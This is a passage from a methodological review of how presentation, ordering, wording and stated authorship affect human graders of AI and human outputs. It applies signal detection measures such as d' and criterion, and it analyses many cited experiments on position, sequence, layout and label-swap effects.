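In the earlier example, two graders followed a suggestion on a random half of the items. Unaided, each was 75% accurate, with a d' of 1.35. A suggestion that is right 90% of the time raises d' to 1.87, and one chosen by coin toss lowers it to 0.64, because the graders' measured sensitivity now includes the suggestion's own accuracy. Their c stays at 0 throughout.

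Analysing the "yes" and "no" suggestions separately removes that part. Each grader then has a d' of 0.83 after either suggestion, with a c of −0.73 after a "yes" and 0.73 after a "no", whatever the suggestion's accuracy. The d' is below 1.35 because the grader didn't judge some of the items. A grader who read every item and only moved the threshold would still have a d' of 1.35. Randomised studies of suggested labels can make this comparison if they record which suggestion each grader saw.

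A regression can test both changes at once. Let s be ½ for good answers and −½ for bad ones, and let x be 0 under the old presentation and 1 under the new one:

z(probability of "yes") = (d' + δ × x) × s − (c + κ × x).

The term δ is the change in sensitivity and κ is the change in criterion. *The Modified Imitation Game* uses this approach for judges who try to tell pretenders from other people. It treats any effect that depends on the type of case as a change in sensitivity and any other effect as bias. The meaning of c depends on how s is coded. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* codes true statements as 1 and false ones as 0, so its c is measured from the centre of the evidence for false statements, and a change in d' alone would also show up as a change in c.

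A study can easily miss a change in d' because the standard error of d' is twice that of c, so detecting a change of the same size takes four times as many judgements. For a grader who is 75% accurate, a change of 0.36 in d' reaches two standard errors after about 460 judgements under each presentation, while the same change in c reaches it after about 115.

*Wording can change sensitivity.* The most direct evidence comes from *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026). Participants saw a short story and two correct answers to a question about it, one written by a person and one by a GPT model. Some had to find the human's answer and others the AI's. Each pair appeared in both orders with both instructions, and 3,824 people made one judgement each. The table gives d' without the division by √2.

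| Answers compared | "Find the AI's answer" | "Find the human's answer" |
|---|---|---|
| Human and GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| Human and GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |

Finding one answer also identifies the other, so the two instructions ask for the same information. The differences were still significant (p = 0.018 for GPT-4 and 0.004 for GPT-5). In the GPT-4 comparison, people showed no significant lean towards either position under either instruction, so the wording appears to have changed d' and not c. Some people may have misread the instruction and picked the wrong author, but that is unlikely to explain the GPT-5 result, because the two d' values correspond to accuracies of roughly 65% and 55%. To produce that gap, about a third of the people looking for the human's answer would have had to misread the instruction.

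Each person made only one judgement, so Zhao and colleagues pooled different people's choices to calculate d' and c for each pair of answers. If some people lean towards the first answer and others towards the second, these biases cancel out in c but still lower d'. Each pair had only four judgements per order, so with the usual correction its d' cannot exceed 2.56.

*Order can change sensitivity too.* Ellinghaus, Bausenhart and colleagues (2024), in *Order effects in stimulus discrimination challenge established models of comparative judgement*, reviewed experiments in which people compared two sounds, lights or durations, one after the other. One was a fixed standard and the other varied. On average, people could detect smaller differences when the standard came first. The standardised effect was −0.61 for durations (95% interval −0.82 to −0.40) and −0.86 for other stimuli (−1.07 to −0.65).

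One explanation is that people blend the first stimulus with their memory of earlier trials. This barely changes a standard that is always the same. But if memory makes up 30% of the blend and the varying stimulus comes first, people lose about 30% of its difference from the standard. Projects that compare every AI system with the same baseline answer have a similar design, so their graders might discriminate better with the baseline first. But written answers are very different from tones, and graders who see both answers on one screen can reread them.

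Grader A's two rates are equally consistent with a lean toward the first answer and with no lean but a better ability to recognise the better answer when it comes first. Adding pairs of equal quality would distinguish the two explanations, because a grader with a lean favours the first answer even when neither is better.

Two studies that don't involve AI outputs also examine changes to the display or the grader, and both model sensitivity and criterion separately. *Dynamic Displays Enhance the Ability to Discriminate Genuine and Posed Facial Expressions* reports better discrimination when faces move, and *Perceptual sensitivity is modulated by what others can see* reports that sensitivity changes with the social context.

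In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), training improved discrimination without a significant shift in bias. The analysts' d' rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003), while c moved 0.12 towards "AI" (p = 0.230). A larger shift in c was possible because they studied 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones, which might have made them more inclined to answer "AI" for any image.

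### Unequal variance

Good and bad outputs may not vary by the same amount. Wrong answers, for instance, can range from absurd to almost right. When the spreads differ, a shift in the criterion can look like a change in sensitivity.

Suppose a grader looks for wrong answers, and the evidence of an error has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers, and a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for wrong ones. With a threshold of 0.25, the grader flags 80% of wrong answers and 40% of correct ones, and the formula gives a d' of 1.08. If a new instruction raises the threshold to 1.25, the grader flags 57% of wrong answers and 11% of correct ones. d' then appears to rise to 1.42, even though the grader can tell the answers apart no better than before.

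Asking for confidence ratings solves this, because each step on the rating scale acts as a separate threshold with its own hit and false-alarm rates. If the variances are equal, plotting z(H) against z(F) for each threshold should give a straight line with a slope of 1. In the example, the slope would be 1/1.5 = 0.67.

Ratings also give a measure that needs no threshold, the area under the curve (AUC). Here, it is the chance that a random AI-written text gets a higher "AI" rating than a random human-written one. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.82 for people judging short German chat messages, equivalent to a d' of 1.29 under equal variance. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 called at most 16% of the AI messages "AI", but its confidence ratings gave AUCs of 0.69 to 0.90, depending on the prompt, so it could discriminate fairly well despite its low hit rate.

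Pairwise choice largely avoids the problem of unequal variances. Swapping the order of two answers reverses the sign of the difference in evidence without changing its spread, so the variances are equal even if one kind of answer varies more than the other. This no longer holds if graders weight the first and second answers differently.

### Pooling graders and hierarchical models

Calculating one d' from all graders' combined hits and false alarms underestimates sensitivity if the graders have different criteria. This pooling is tempting when each grader has labelled few items. Two graders with a d' of 1.5 and criteria of 1 and −1 have an average hit rate of 68% and an average false-alarm rate of 32%, which gives a pooled d' of 0.94. A presentation that makes graders' criteria vary more would therefore seem to lower their sensitivity.

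Calculating d' for each person separately has the opposite weakness, which *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates. In the experiment, 786 people worked in online groups of three and then judged whether each teammate was an AI. The pooled d' was 0.117, not significantly above zero. Individual values had a mean of −0.012 and a standard deviation of 0.697. Yan and colleagues conclude that people were uniformly poor at the task, but these figures can't show whether a few were good at it, because each person judged only two teammates. With one AI and one human to judge and the usual correction, guessing alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.87.

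Yan and colleagues also describe the lean towards "human" as slight, because another measure of bias, β, was 1.065. But β equals e raised to the power c × d', so it stays close to 1 whenever d' is near zero, even if the lean is strong. Their hit rate of 31.7% and false-alarm rate of 27.6% give a c of 0.54, which is a considerable lean. Part of it comes from counting "not sure" as a failure to say "AI", and c falls to 0.37 when those answers are excluded.

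A hierarchical model avoids both extremes by giving each grader a d' and a c and pulling these towards the group average, as the hierarchical Dawid-Skene model does with error tables. *A tutorial for deception detection analysis* (Vuorre and Zloteanu, 2023) provides code for fitting such models, and *Susceptibility to online misinformation* uses one to study how people judge true and false headlines. For ratings, *Metacognition for Spelling in Higher Education Students with Dyslexia* fits a single d' with a separate criterion for each step of a three-level scale.

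The regression with δ and κ can be extended in the same way, by giving each grader a separate value of each. The spread of κ then measures how much the effect of presentation on bias varies between graders, and the spread of δ measures how much its effect on discrimination varies. The model cannot compensate for having only a handful of labels from each grader under each presentation.

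## Experiments that vary order and screen layout

To find a presentation effect that all graders share, researchers have to show the same outputs in at least two ways and compare the labels. Most of these experiments measure the average effect on labels. Few have reference labels, so it is often unclear whether graders became less accurate.

### Left or right position

If the better answer always appears in the same position, a preference for that position looks like good judgement. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered multiple-choice questions themselves. In one set of questions, the correct answer was always the first option, and people chose it 38.2% of the time. In other sets, where the options were in random order, people chose the first option 20.9% of the time. The paper treats the higher rate as position bias, but people who knew some of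 the answers would also exceed the 25% expected from guessing. Only the rate under random order is evidence about position, and it suggests a slight preference against the first option. In *PerSo* (2026), a benchmark on persuasion, human participants mostly saw the right answer second, and the paper warns that their choices partly reflect which answer was correct.

Having annotators also rate each answer on its own can partly show whether they prefer the first answer for its position or its quality. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 graduate students compared 720 pairs of chatbot answers side by side and also rated every answer alone. In the comparisons, they preferred the first answer in 43% of cases and the second in 37%. But the first answers also got more top ratings when they appeared alone (23% against 16%), so Dsouza and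 Kovatchev attribute the imbalance to quality. A small bias toward the first position could still contribute.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of position more directly by randomizing where chatbots appeared on the screen. In the study, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four anonymous chatbots at once, in four panels, and then ranked them. Each person did this for four topics. If position had no effect, each panel would contain the top-ranked chatbot 25% of the time. The actual shares for panels A to D were 24.1%, 23.2%, 24.1% and 28.6%. Only panel D had a significant advantage, with an odds ratio of 1.19 (p = 0.006).

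That odds ratio is equivalent to a pull of 0.17 logits, so people would choose a chatbot in panel D over an equally good one in panel A 54% of the time. Graders A and B in the earlier example had a pull of 0.5 logits. With a pull of 0.17, the gap between their accuracy scores would shrink from nearly 12 points to about 4.

This calculation assumes that a result from four panels carries over to a pair. Presentation may not explain the whole effect, because people wrote their own follow-up messages in each panel, so the conversations in panel D may have differed from those in the other panels. The rankings had no right answer, so they can't be used to measure accuracy. Kirk and colleagues report only the average lean, and people who lean strongly in different directions could also produce shares near 25%.

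Measurements of position bias in language models can't replace measurements in people. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o simulate each participant, and in one version of the simulation it ranked panel A best 33.8% of the time and panel D 15.0%. The human bias was much weaker and ran in the opposite direction. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) swapped the order of answers for language-model judges, which chose the first slot both times in 15.0% of comparisons and the second slot both times in 4.2%.

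Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a public leaderboard built from many users' choices between a left and a right answer. The ranking model includes a constant term that could absorb a general lean to one side, but the report doesn't give its value. About 60% of the users had made three comparisons or fewer, too few to estimate a lean for each person.

### Place in the sequence and the previous item

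The previous item can also influence a grader's next label. Under assimilation, a grader who has just seen a good translation rates the next one higher. Under contrast, the grader rates it lower because it looks poor by comparison. In yes-or-no tasks, the gambler's fallacy can look like contrast, because a grader who expects a balanced mix of answers leans towards "no" after saying "yes". To distinguish the two, a researcher can compare the labels that follow clear "yes" items with those that follow borderline ones. Contrast should be stronger after a clear "yes" item, while the fallacy depends only on the answer the grader gave.

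Fatigue and learning can also change labels during a session, and neighbouring items may get similar labels because they really are similar. A regression can help to separate these explanations if each grader sees the items in a different random order:

label(j, t) = Q(t) − ρ(j) + a × Q(t − 1) + b × t + noise.

Here Q(t) is the quality of the item in position t of grader j's sequence, and ρ(j) is the grader's severity. The coefficient a is positive for assimilation and negative for contrast, and b measures drift over the session. The quality values should come from other people's labels. If they came from grader j's own previous label, a spell of strictness would look like assimilation, because it lowers several labels in a row.

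| Explanation | Label after a better previous item | Label later in the session | Label before a better next item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assimilation | Higher | Same | Same |
| Contrast | Lower | Same | Same |
| Fatigue or learning | Same | May drift | Same |
| Neighbours really are similar | Higher | Same | Higher |

The last column works as a check because an item the grader has not yet seen cannot influence the label. Reference labels help separate fatigue from learning, since learning should raise accuracy and fatigue should lower it.

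In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) used a simpler regression on existing data to predict each label from the worker's previous label and an expert label. In two yes-or-no tasks, workers with at least 60% accuracy tended to avoid repeating their previous label. Its coefficient was −0.169 logits when they judged whether one sentence follows from another, and −0.567 when they judged which of two events came first. A worker who would say "true" half the time after a "false" would therefore say it after a "true" 46% of the time in the first task and 36% in the second. With all workers included, the coefficients were −0.102 and 0.198 and neither was significant, probably because some workers gave every item the same label.

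Ratings of machine translations showed the opposite pattern. Workers scored 100 translations in a row using a slider that started at the midpoint each time. After standardising the scores, Mathur and colleagues found a coefficient of 0.030 for good workers and 0.192 for workers whose scores were poor enough to be rejected. For good workers, the coefficient fell from 0.044 in the first third of the session to 0.015 in the last, which suggests that they were still settling on a scale at the start. The rejected workers showed no such decline.

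The 0.030 figure is probably too low. Mathur and colleagues had no expert scores for the translations, so they used the average score from good workers as the reference. These workers all saw the translations in the same order, so the reference already includes any order effect they shared. When the reference is left out, translations that followed a high-scoring one received scores 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a low-scoring one. A coefficient of 0.030 would produce a gap of only about 0.07.

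Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced the gap to 0.12. A period when one worker scored more strictly would mostly cancel out in this average, so the remaining gap probably comes from the neighbouring translations. It could also have arisen by chance, because the order was fixed and good translations may have happened to follow other good ones.

Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a different random order, which turns the sequence effect into noise that averages out across workers. Their results suggest that the effect is stronger in poorer graders, but they compared groups and did not estimate the effect for individuals. Careless use of the slider could also explain both the poor scores and the stronger sequence effect.

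In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) tested whether the tweet labels collected by Kern and colleagues changed over the course of a batch. Annotators labelled the last of the 50 tweets in a batch as hate speech about 2.8 percentage points less often than the first, and as offensive about 4.5 points less often. Beck and colleagues suspect fatigue or boredom. Without reference labels, learning is just as plausible, because annotators may have applied both labels too often at the start.

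The drift is less certain than the reported p-values below 0.001 suggest. The standard errors appear to treat all 44,550 labels as independent, but all 15 annotators of a tweet saw it at the same place in the batch. A few very hateful tweets near the start of their batches could therefore create a trend. If two annotators' labels of the same tweet have a correlation of 0.3 (an assumed value), the correct standard errors are 2.3 times as large. The trend for hate speech is then 1.7 standard errors from zero, and the trend for offensive language is 2.5. The fixed order also prevented Beck and colleagues from testing for contrast or assimilation.

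In *Modeling and mitigating human annotation errors to design efficient stream processing systems*, Pandey, Purohit and colleagues (2022) measured how accurately crowdworkers categorized tweets about hurricanes. The workers labelled short sequences of tweets whose correct categories were known. Three tweets in each sequence belonged to a rare category, people affected by the disaster. Two came early and the third came after a long gap, and the three swapped places between versions of the task. The error rates were 32% and 18% for the early tweets and 48% for the late one (p = 0.03). Pandey and colleagues conclude that people lose track of a category they haven't seen for a while.

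Fatigue could produce the same result, since the late tweet was also the last in the sequence. A second sequence, which had even gaps, provides some evidence against fatigue, because the error rate for the last of the three tweets was only 18%. But different people labelled it, and the analysis used only 44 responses to one sequence and 38 to the other. Pandey and colleagues did not estimate how much individual workers differed in their response to the gap.

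### Conversational or random order

The previous item sometimes helps a grader judge the next one correctly. In *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering on Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations*, Jaiswal, Aldeneh and colleagues (2019) collected emotion ratings for 2,574 clips cut from spoken monologues. One group of workers heard each monologue's clips in their original order, and another heard clips from all speakers in random order. Eight workers in each group rated how excited (activation) and how positive (valence) the speaker sounded.

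The original order raised the average valence rating from 5.26 to 5.37. It also brought workers' activation and valence ratings closer to the speakers' ratings of their own emotions, which means workers were more accurate if the speakers' ratings are used as the reference labels. For recordings made outside exam season, the average difference from the speaker's own rating fell from 1.82 to 1.67 for activation and from 1.20 to 1.12 for valence.

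It also made the workers agree less. The spread between their ratings of the same clip rose from 1.55 to 1.62 for activation and from 1.07 to 1.14 for valence. A project that chose the order with the best agreement would have ended up with ratings further from the speakers' own.

The gain in accuracy may come partly from how the speakers rated themselves. They gave one rating per monologue section, not one per clip, so workers who heard a whole section in order could form an overall impression that matched this rating better. Jaiswal and colleagues compared averages and did not examine whether some workers used context better than others. They suggest that context affects people differently, but a wider spread between workers could also be noise.

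The order also affected models trained on the ratings, but in different directions for valence and activation. Models given one clip at a time made smaller errors in predicting valence when trained on random-order ratings (1.13 against 1.20). For activation, errors were smaller with original-order ratings (0.91 against 1.00), but this difference was not significant.

### Other outputs on the same screen

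When several outputs share a screen, a grader can compare them directly. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators marked errors in English-to-Japanese translations and scored each one from 0 to 100. The translations came from nine machine translation systems and a human translator. Each screen showed one to four translations of the same document, in random combinations.

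Zouhar and colleagues could measure how neighbouring translations affected a score because the same translation could appear beside stronger or weaker ones on different screens. A stronger neighbour lowered a score by about 0.5 points on average. Their estimates ranged from 0.2 to 1.4 points, depending on how many translations were on the screen and whether they used the neighbours' highest or average score. They report no margin of error.

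Half a point is small compared with the 18.7 points between the best and worst systems when three translations shared a screen, but it is close to the 0.6 points between the top two systems and larger than the 0.1 between two others. Random combinations protect the ranking by giving every system a mix of neighbours. The mixes still differ, because the best system never has a stronger neighbour and the worst always does. Contrast will therefore slightly widen the gaps between systems, even if their order stays the same.

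The number of translations on the screen affected scores more than the quality of the translations did. Across the ten sources, the average score was 72.9 for translations shown alone, 79.7 for two at a time, 76.9 for three and 76.8 for four. The human translation ranked fifth when translations appeared alone and third when they appeared in threes or fours. Some of these differences may come from chance or from which translators scored which documents. A translation's position on the screen had very little effect on its scores.

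Seeing three translations at once also brought the translators' scores closer together. Two people's scores for the same translation differed by 17.0 points on average, compared with 20.0 when translations appeared alone. Closer scores aren't necessarily more accurate. The translators marked 1.5 errors per segment with three translations on the screen and 1.9 with one, and without a list of known errors, we can't tell whether they missed more real errors or marked fewer false ones. The results are averages, so they don't show which translators the neighbouring translations influenced most.

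In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, students agreed with each other about equally well whether they compared two answers side by side or rated them separately. Two students judged each pair, and the weighted kappa was 0.40 for their side-by-side preferences and 0.38 for preferences derived from their separate ratings. AI developers often collect side-by-side preferences because they expect them to be more reliable than separate ratings.

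However, the same student favoured the same answer, or had no preference, in both formats for only 60% of pairs. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the formats measure related but different things. But the students didn't repeat either format, so it's unclear how much of the disagreement came from students simply changing their minds. In the three-day retest of chatbot comparisons described earlier, people repeated only 68.0% of their preferences even though the format stayed the same.

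A student's preferences in the two formats agreed with a kappa of 0.50, higher than the agreement between two students using the same format, so changing the format altered preferences less than changing the student did. Every student used both formats, so Dsouza and Kovatchev could have checked whether some were more sensitive to the format than others, but they report only pooled figures. They also had no reference labels to show which format produced better judgements.

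### One question per screen or several

A project that asks several questions about each output can put them on one screen or spread them across several. In the experiment described earlier, Kern and colleagues compared five such designs for labelling hate speech and offensive language in tweets. They then trained BERT, a language model often used to classify text, on the labels from each design. The table gives the share of tweets with each label and the models' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on "yes" and "no" cases.

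| Design | Hate speech | Offensive | Model accuracy, hate speech | Model accuracy, offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% | 69.0% | 77.2% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% | 70.4% | 79.2% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive first | 28.2% | 58.5% | 68.1% | 80.2% |
| Whole batch for hate speech, then for offensive | 33.5% | 54.4% | 70.1% | 79.7% |
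| Whole batch for offensive, then for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% | 69.6% | 79.4% |

Annotators applied both labels least often when the questions shared a screen, possibly because they could tick a single box and move on, while separate screens made them consider each question. When they labelled the whole batch twice, each label was more common if it came first. This is consistent with fatigue during the second pass, although by then the annotators had also seen all the tweets.

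Question order mattered less with two screens per tweet. Hate-speech labels were 1.4 points more common when the hate-speech question came first. Kern and colleagues report this difference as highly significant (t = 5.93), but with about 9,000 labels per design, it is only about two standard errors, even if all the labels were independent.

An earlier experiment by members of the same team, published in 2022, found a larger effect of question order. Annotators labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. Splitting the questions over two screens lowered the share of offensive-language labels from 40.0% to 35.4% or 33.8% in the earlier experiment, but raised it by about seven points in the later one. The size and even the direction of a layout effect can change from one study to another, so a correction estimated in one project may be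 wrong for the next.

The designs had modest effects on the trained models' accuracy, which varied by 3.0 points for offensive language and 2.3 points for hate speech. The test labels came from annotators in all five designs, so accuracy here measures how well a model predicts people's labels, not how often it is right. The model trained on one-screen labels did worst on offensive language partly because most of the test labels came from designs in which annotators used the offensive label more often. But if each model had simply learned a different standard from its design, the models should have done better on test labels from the same design as their training labels, and they did not.

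## Experiments that vary wording and the stated source

Rewording the instructions may change the question graders are answering, whereas moving an answer to the other side of the screen does not. If the question changes, a different label may be correct. Telling graders who wrote a text raises a similar problem, because the source may be real evidence of quality.

### Different instructions for the same items

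Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, tested instructions on items with reference labels. They asked 307 online annotators whether 100 photographed building entrances were barrier-free for a person in a wheelchair, and randomly gave each annotator one of three instructions:

- The vague standard required an entrance to be "accessible for wheelchair users without help by another person".
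- The incomplete rules said that entrances must have no steps, apart from a small doorstep if technically necessary, and that ramps must be safe and easy to use.
- The full rules also limited doorsteps to 2 cm and required ramps to have a handrail.

Accuracy was 74.9% with the standard, 76.8% with the incomplete rules and 85.6% with the full rules. But one of the researchers had used the full rules to make the reference labels. A ramp without a handrail fails those rules even if most wheelchair users could get up it alone, so an annotator who had seen only the standard could answer sensibly and still be marked wrong.

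This probably explains much of the difference, since nearly all the gain came with the doorstep limit and the handrail. Some annotators could also earn a bonus for accuracy, which made a significant difference only under the full rules. That fits the same explanation, because annotators can't apply a requirement they haven't been told about, however hard they try, though the bonus added only about two points overall. A fairer test of the instructions would score only the photographs that have the same right answer under all three versions, such as an entrance up a flight of stairs.

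In the study by Zhao and colleagues described earlier, each pair had the same correct answer under both instructions, so the difference in d' between the instructions was a real difference in performance.

### Facts and rule violations

Two questions that seem equivalent can get different answers. For *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues wrote simple codes for office clothing, school meals, dogs in flats and online comments. Each code banned three features, such as a high sugar content in meals. One group of crowdworkers said which features were present, without seeing the code, and the researchers counted any "yes" as a violation. Another group read the code and said whether the item broke it. For each code, each group labelled 2,000 items, with 20 labels per item.

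Workers who judged the features produced more violations. The average difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. Telling these workers what the judgement was for, such as whether clothes would suit an office or school, did not remove the difference.

Part of the difference may come from combining three answers into one. If workers wrongly tick each absent feature 5% of the time, 14% of acceptable items will count as violations. The second group also marked 11 of the 12 individual features less often, but they did this after giving a verdict and may have matched their ticks to it.

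The two groups' labels differed significantly for 37.8% of individual meals but only 3.5% of individual comments. The figure for comments is no more than chance would produce at the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

If the difference is real, it isn't clear that either group made mistakes. "Large dog" has no exact boundary, and people may reasonably set it higher when a "yes" means that someone has broken a rule. Balagopalan and colleagues use the second group's labels as the standard for AI models that judge violations. By that standard, models trained on the first group's labels find too many violations, and a human grader who had been asked only about features would also look too strict.

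According to Kern and colleagues, differences caused by the design of the task are noise if each item has one true label, but if the labels from different designs are equally valid, the design has changed the concept that the labels measure. They cite survey research in which people answered differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" or "allow" cigarette advertising on television. Such effects are larger for opinions than for facts, so they probably matter more for ratings of helpfulness or offensiveness than for checks of a date or a sum.

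### The default answer

Instructions can also change accuracy while the question stays the same. In an invented example, a grader with a d' of 1.35 judges whether answers are correct. The instruction "Mark it correct unless you find an error" gives a criterion of −0.5, and "mark it wrong unless you can confirm it" gives 0.5. If 80% of the answers are correct, the grader scores 82% with the first instruction and 63% with the second. If only 20% are correct, the scores swap. The d' is the same throughout, so accuracy would be a poor measure of skill when comparing projects with different defaults.

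### The label-swap design

Studies of the stated source keep the question fixed and change what graders believe about the author. If every label is true, a preference for the human texts could come from the writing or from the label. To separate these effects, a label-swap design also shows the same human texts labeled as AI and the same AI texts labeled as human.

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, used this design with 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one anecdote in many styles. GPT-4 wrote its own version of each passage. Each of 556 people saw five pairs, with no labels, true labels or swapped labels, and chose the passage in each pair that better matched the named style. The table shows how often people chose each text when they saw labels.

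| True source | Labelled as human | Labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Queneau | 52.2% | 38.5% |
| GPT-4 | 61.5% | 47.8% |

The human label adds 13.7 points when the text is the same (within a row), and GPT-4's passages score 9.3 points higher than Queneau's under the same label (within a column). An experiment that used only the true labels would have shown a slight preference for Queneau, 52.2% to 47.8%.

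Without labels, people chose GPT-4's passages 55.3% of the time, a lead of 10.6 points. The blind comparison therefore gives nearly the same difference between the texts as the swapped design, but it can't show how much a label would have changed the choices.

On the logit scale, the label moved choices by 0.28 in either direction, compared with 0.5 for the effect of answer order on graders A and B. Some of the label's effect may come from Queneau's reputation, because the human label named him and his translator. Haverals and Martin found a similar bias with neutral labels, but they tested those only on AI models. The models' bias with the original labels was 34.3 points, so the models are a poor guide to how people would respond.

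Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, found larger effects with the plain labels "Human Generated" and "AI Generated". They collected 16,200 judgements from crowdworkers on three tasks. The table shows how often workers preferred the text that a person had actually written.

| Task | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Effect of swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
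| Rephrasing | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% | 33.2 points |
| Summarising news | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% | 37.3 points |
| Persuasive writing | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% | 32.1 points |

The average of the two labelled results is within three points of the unlabelled result on every task, so the labels shifted choices by roughly equal amounts in opposite directions. Workers had little besides the labels to show them which text was human. When asked to guess, they were right about half the time for rephrasing and persuasion and 57% of the time for summaries.

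### Smaller effects when people see one text

Labels seem to matter less when graders judge a single text. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. The researchers labeled it as the work of an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or gave it no label. Of those who saw a label, 92.0% believed it, yet the label had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or how far the message changed their views.

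*Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* reports similar results. Readers who saw an AI label rated trustworthiness at 5.21, compared with 5.38 for readers who saw no source. The difference is 0.14 standard deviations (95% interval −0.01 to 0.28), and the effects on four other ratings were smaller. By the signal detection formulas, the effect of the human label was about 0.25 standard deviations in Haverals and Martin's experiment and 0.6 to 0.7 in Zhu and colleagues'. The comparison is rough because some raters are harsher than others, and this extra variation makes any effect look smaller in standard deviations.

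One possible reason is that opposite labels side by side prompt readers to compare people with machines. *Small Language Models can Outperform Humans in Short Creative Writing* (2024) offers mixed support for this. When readers learned which synopses came from AI, they rated those lower, while their ratings of the human-written ones stayed about the same. But when the researchers said that every synopsis was AI-generated, readers rated both kinds lower on readability and understandability, even though there was no human label to compare with.

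The studies also differ in subject and in what participants were asked, so the format may not be the cause. In *Human or machine?* (Cao and Zhou, 2026), 60 translation students each rated two translations, and half the students saw swapped labels. The students gave lower ratings to translations labelled as AI and revised them more heavily. The study used only two texts, so it is hard to say how far this result applies to others.

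### Differences between graders

Keenan, Karachiwalla and colleagues (2026), in *Man vs. machine*, looked for differences between readers. They randomly varied both the real and the reported author of research blogs for 366 readers in 11 countries, and fitted the regression

rating = b0 + b1 × G + b2 × R + b3 × G × R + controls.

G is 1 if AI wrote the blog, and R is 1 if readers were told that AI wrote it. The label's effect is b2 for a human-written blog and b2 + b3 for an AI-written one, so it can differ between the two.

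The estimate of b2 was not significant. AI-written blogs presented as human-written scored 5 to 6% lower than human-written ones, and telling readers that AI wrote them offset the drop, but both results were significant only at the 10% level. The AI label was also milder than in the other studies, because it included a statement that the authors had reviewed the content and took responsibility for it.

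Readers who had never used AI rated human-written blogs about 0.5 points lower on a 0-to-4 scale when told that AI had written them. Women also penalised the AI label more than men did. These comparisons divide a small sample into many groups, and Keenan and colleagues treat them with caution. But the study of policy messages found no effect, regardless of readers' age, education, political party or experience with AI.

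These experiments don't measure how susceptible any one person is, because Keenan's readers each rated only one blog and Haverals and Martin's participants each saw only one kind of labelling. Showing someone the same text twice with different labels would reveal the deception, so a study of individuals would have to assign labels at random across many different texts. Detecting a shift of 13.7 points in one grader's choices, at two standard errors, would take about 100 pairs with each labelling.

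How much a label sways graders may also depend on whether they can check the answer. One of Queneau's exercises avoids the letter "e", and GPT-4's version broke that rule nine times. People chose it 12 times out of 31 when it was labelled correctly and 6 times out of 33 when it was labelled as human. That drop could be chance, but it is about three standard errors from the average rise of 13.7 points. Even allowing for this being one of 30 styles, the result suggests that the human label helps less when readers can see the mistakes.

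### What blinding leaves in place

Graders who don't know the source may still guess it. In *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays*, experts who had not been told who wrote the essays rated student essays higher on several qualities when they correctly identified the author. The guess may have influenced the rating, or good writing may have led them to guess "student". Zhu and colleagues asked workers to guess the source before choosing, which drew attention to it even in their unlabelled comparison, and asking afterwards would avoid this.

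Another option is to state the same source for every item. Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026), in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, had disabled people compare GPT-4o's notes on prejudiced language with notes drawn from other disabled people, and presented both as AI-generated. Participants agreed with the two sets about equally sentence by sentence, but 43.9% preferred the AI's notes overall and 23.4% preferred the human ones. The stated source can't explain that gap, since it was the same for both. But the study can't show how large the gap would be if participants had been told the true sources, or if both sets had been presented as human.

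### When the source is informative

A grader who takes the source into account may be reasoning well. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that 70% of the answers from source X are correct and 30% of those from source Y, with equal numbers of each. A grader with a d' of 1.35 who ignores the source is right 75% of the time. Under the equal-variance model, the most accurate criterion is

c = ln[(1 − P) / P] / d',

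where P is the share of correct answers from that source. This gives −0.63 for X and 0.63 for Y, so the grader should demand more evidence before accepting an answer from Y.

| Labels | Accuracy if the grader ignores them | Accuracy with these criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Always true | 75.0% | 78.8% |
| Assigned at random | 75.0% | 71.1% |
| Always swapped | 75.0% | 63.4% |

The same habit adds almost four points when the labels are true and subtracts more than eleven when they are swapped. A label-swap study measures how strongly graders respond to the label, but that alone doesn't show that they would do better to ignore it in ordinary work. To find out, a researcher would need to know each source's real accuracy and check whether the grader's criterion moves by more than the formula gives. Questions of taste, such as which passage is more enjoyable, have no such accuracy to compare with.

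The reference presentation determines whether knowledge about sources counts as part of an annotator's skill. Scoring all annotators without source labels measures what they can judge from the text. If a project's graders will always know the source, it makes more sense to score everyone with true source labels, so that this knowledge counts.

Using the source is harder to defend when the aim is to compare sources. With the criteria above, the grader accepts 90% of correct answers from X but only 52% of correct answers from Y. If Y became as accurate as X and the grader kept the old criteria, Y would still receive lower marks, which would seem to confirm its old reputation.

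## Experiments that show graders a suggestion first

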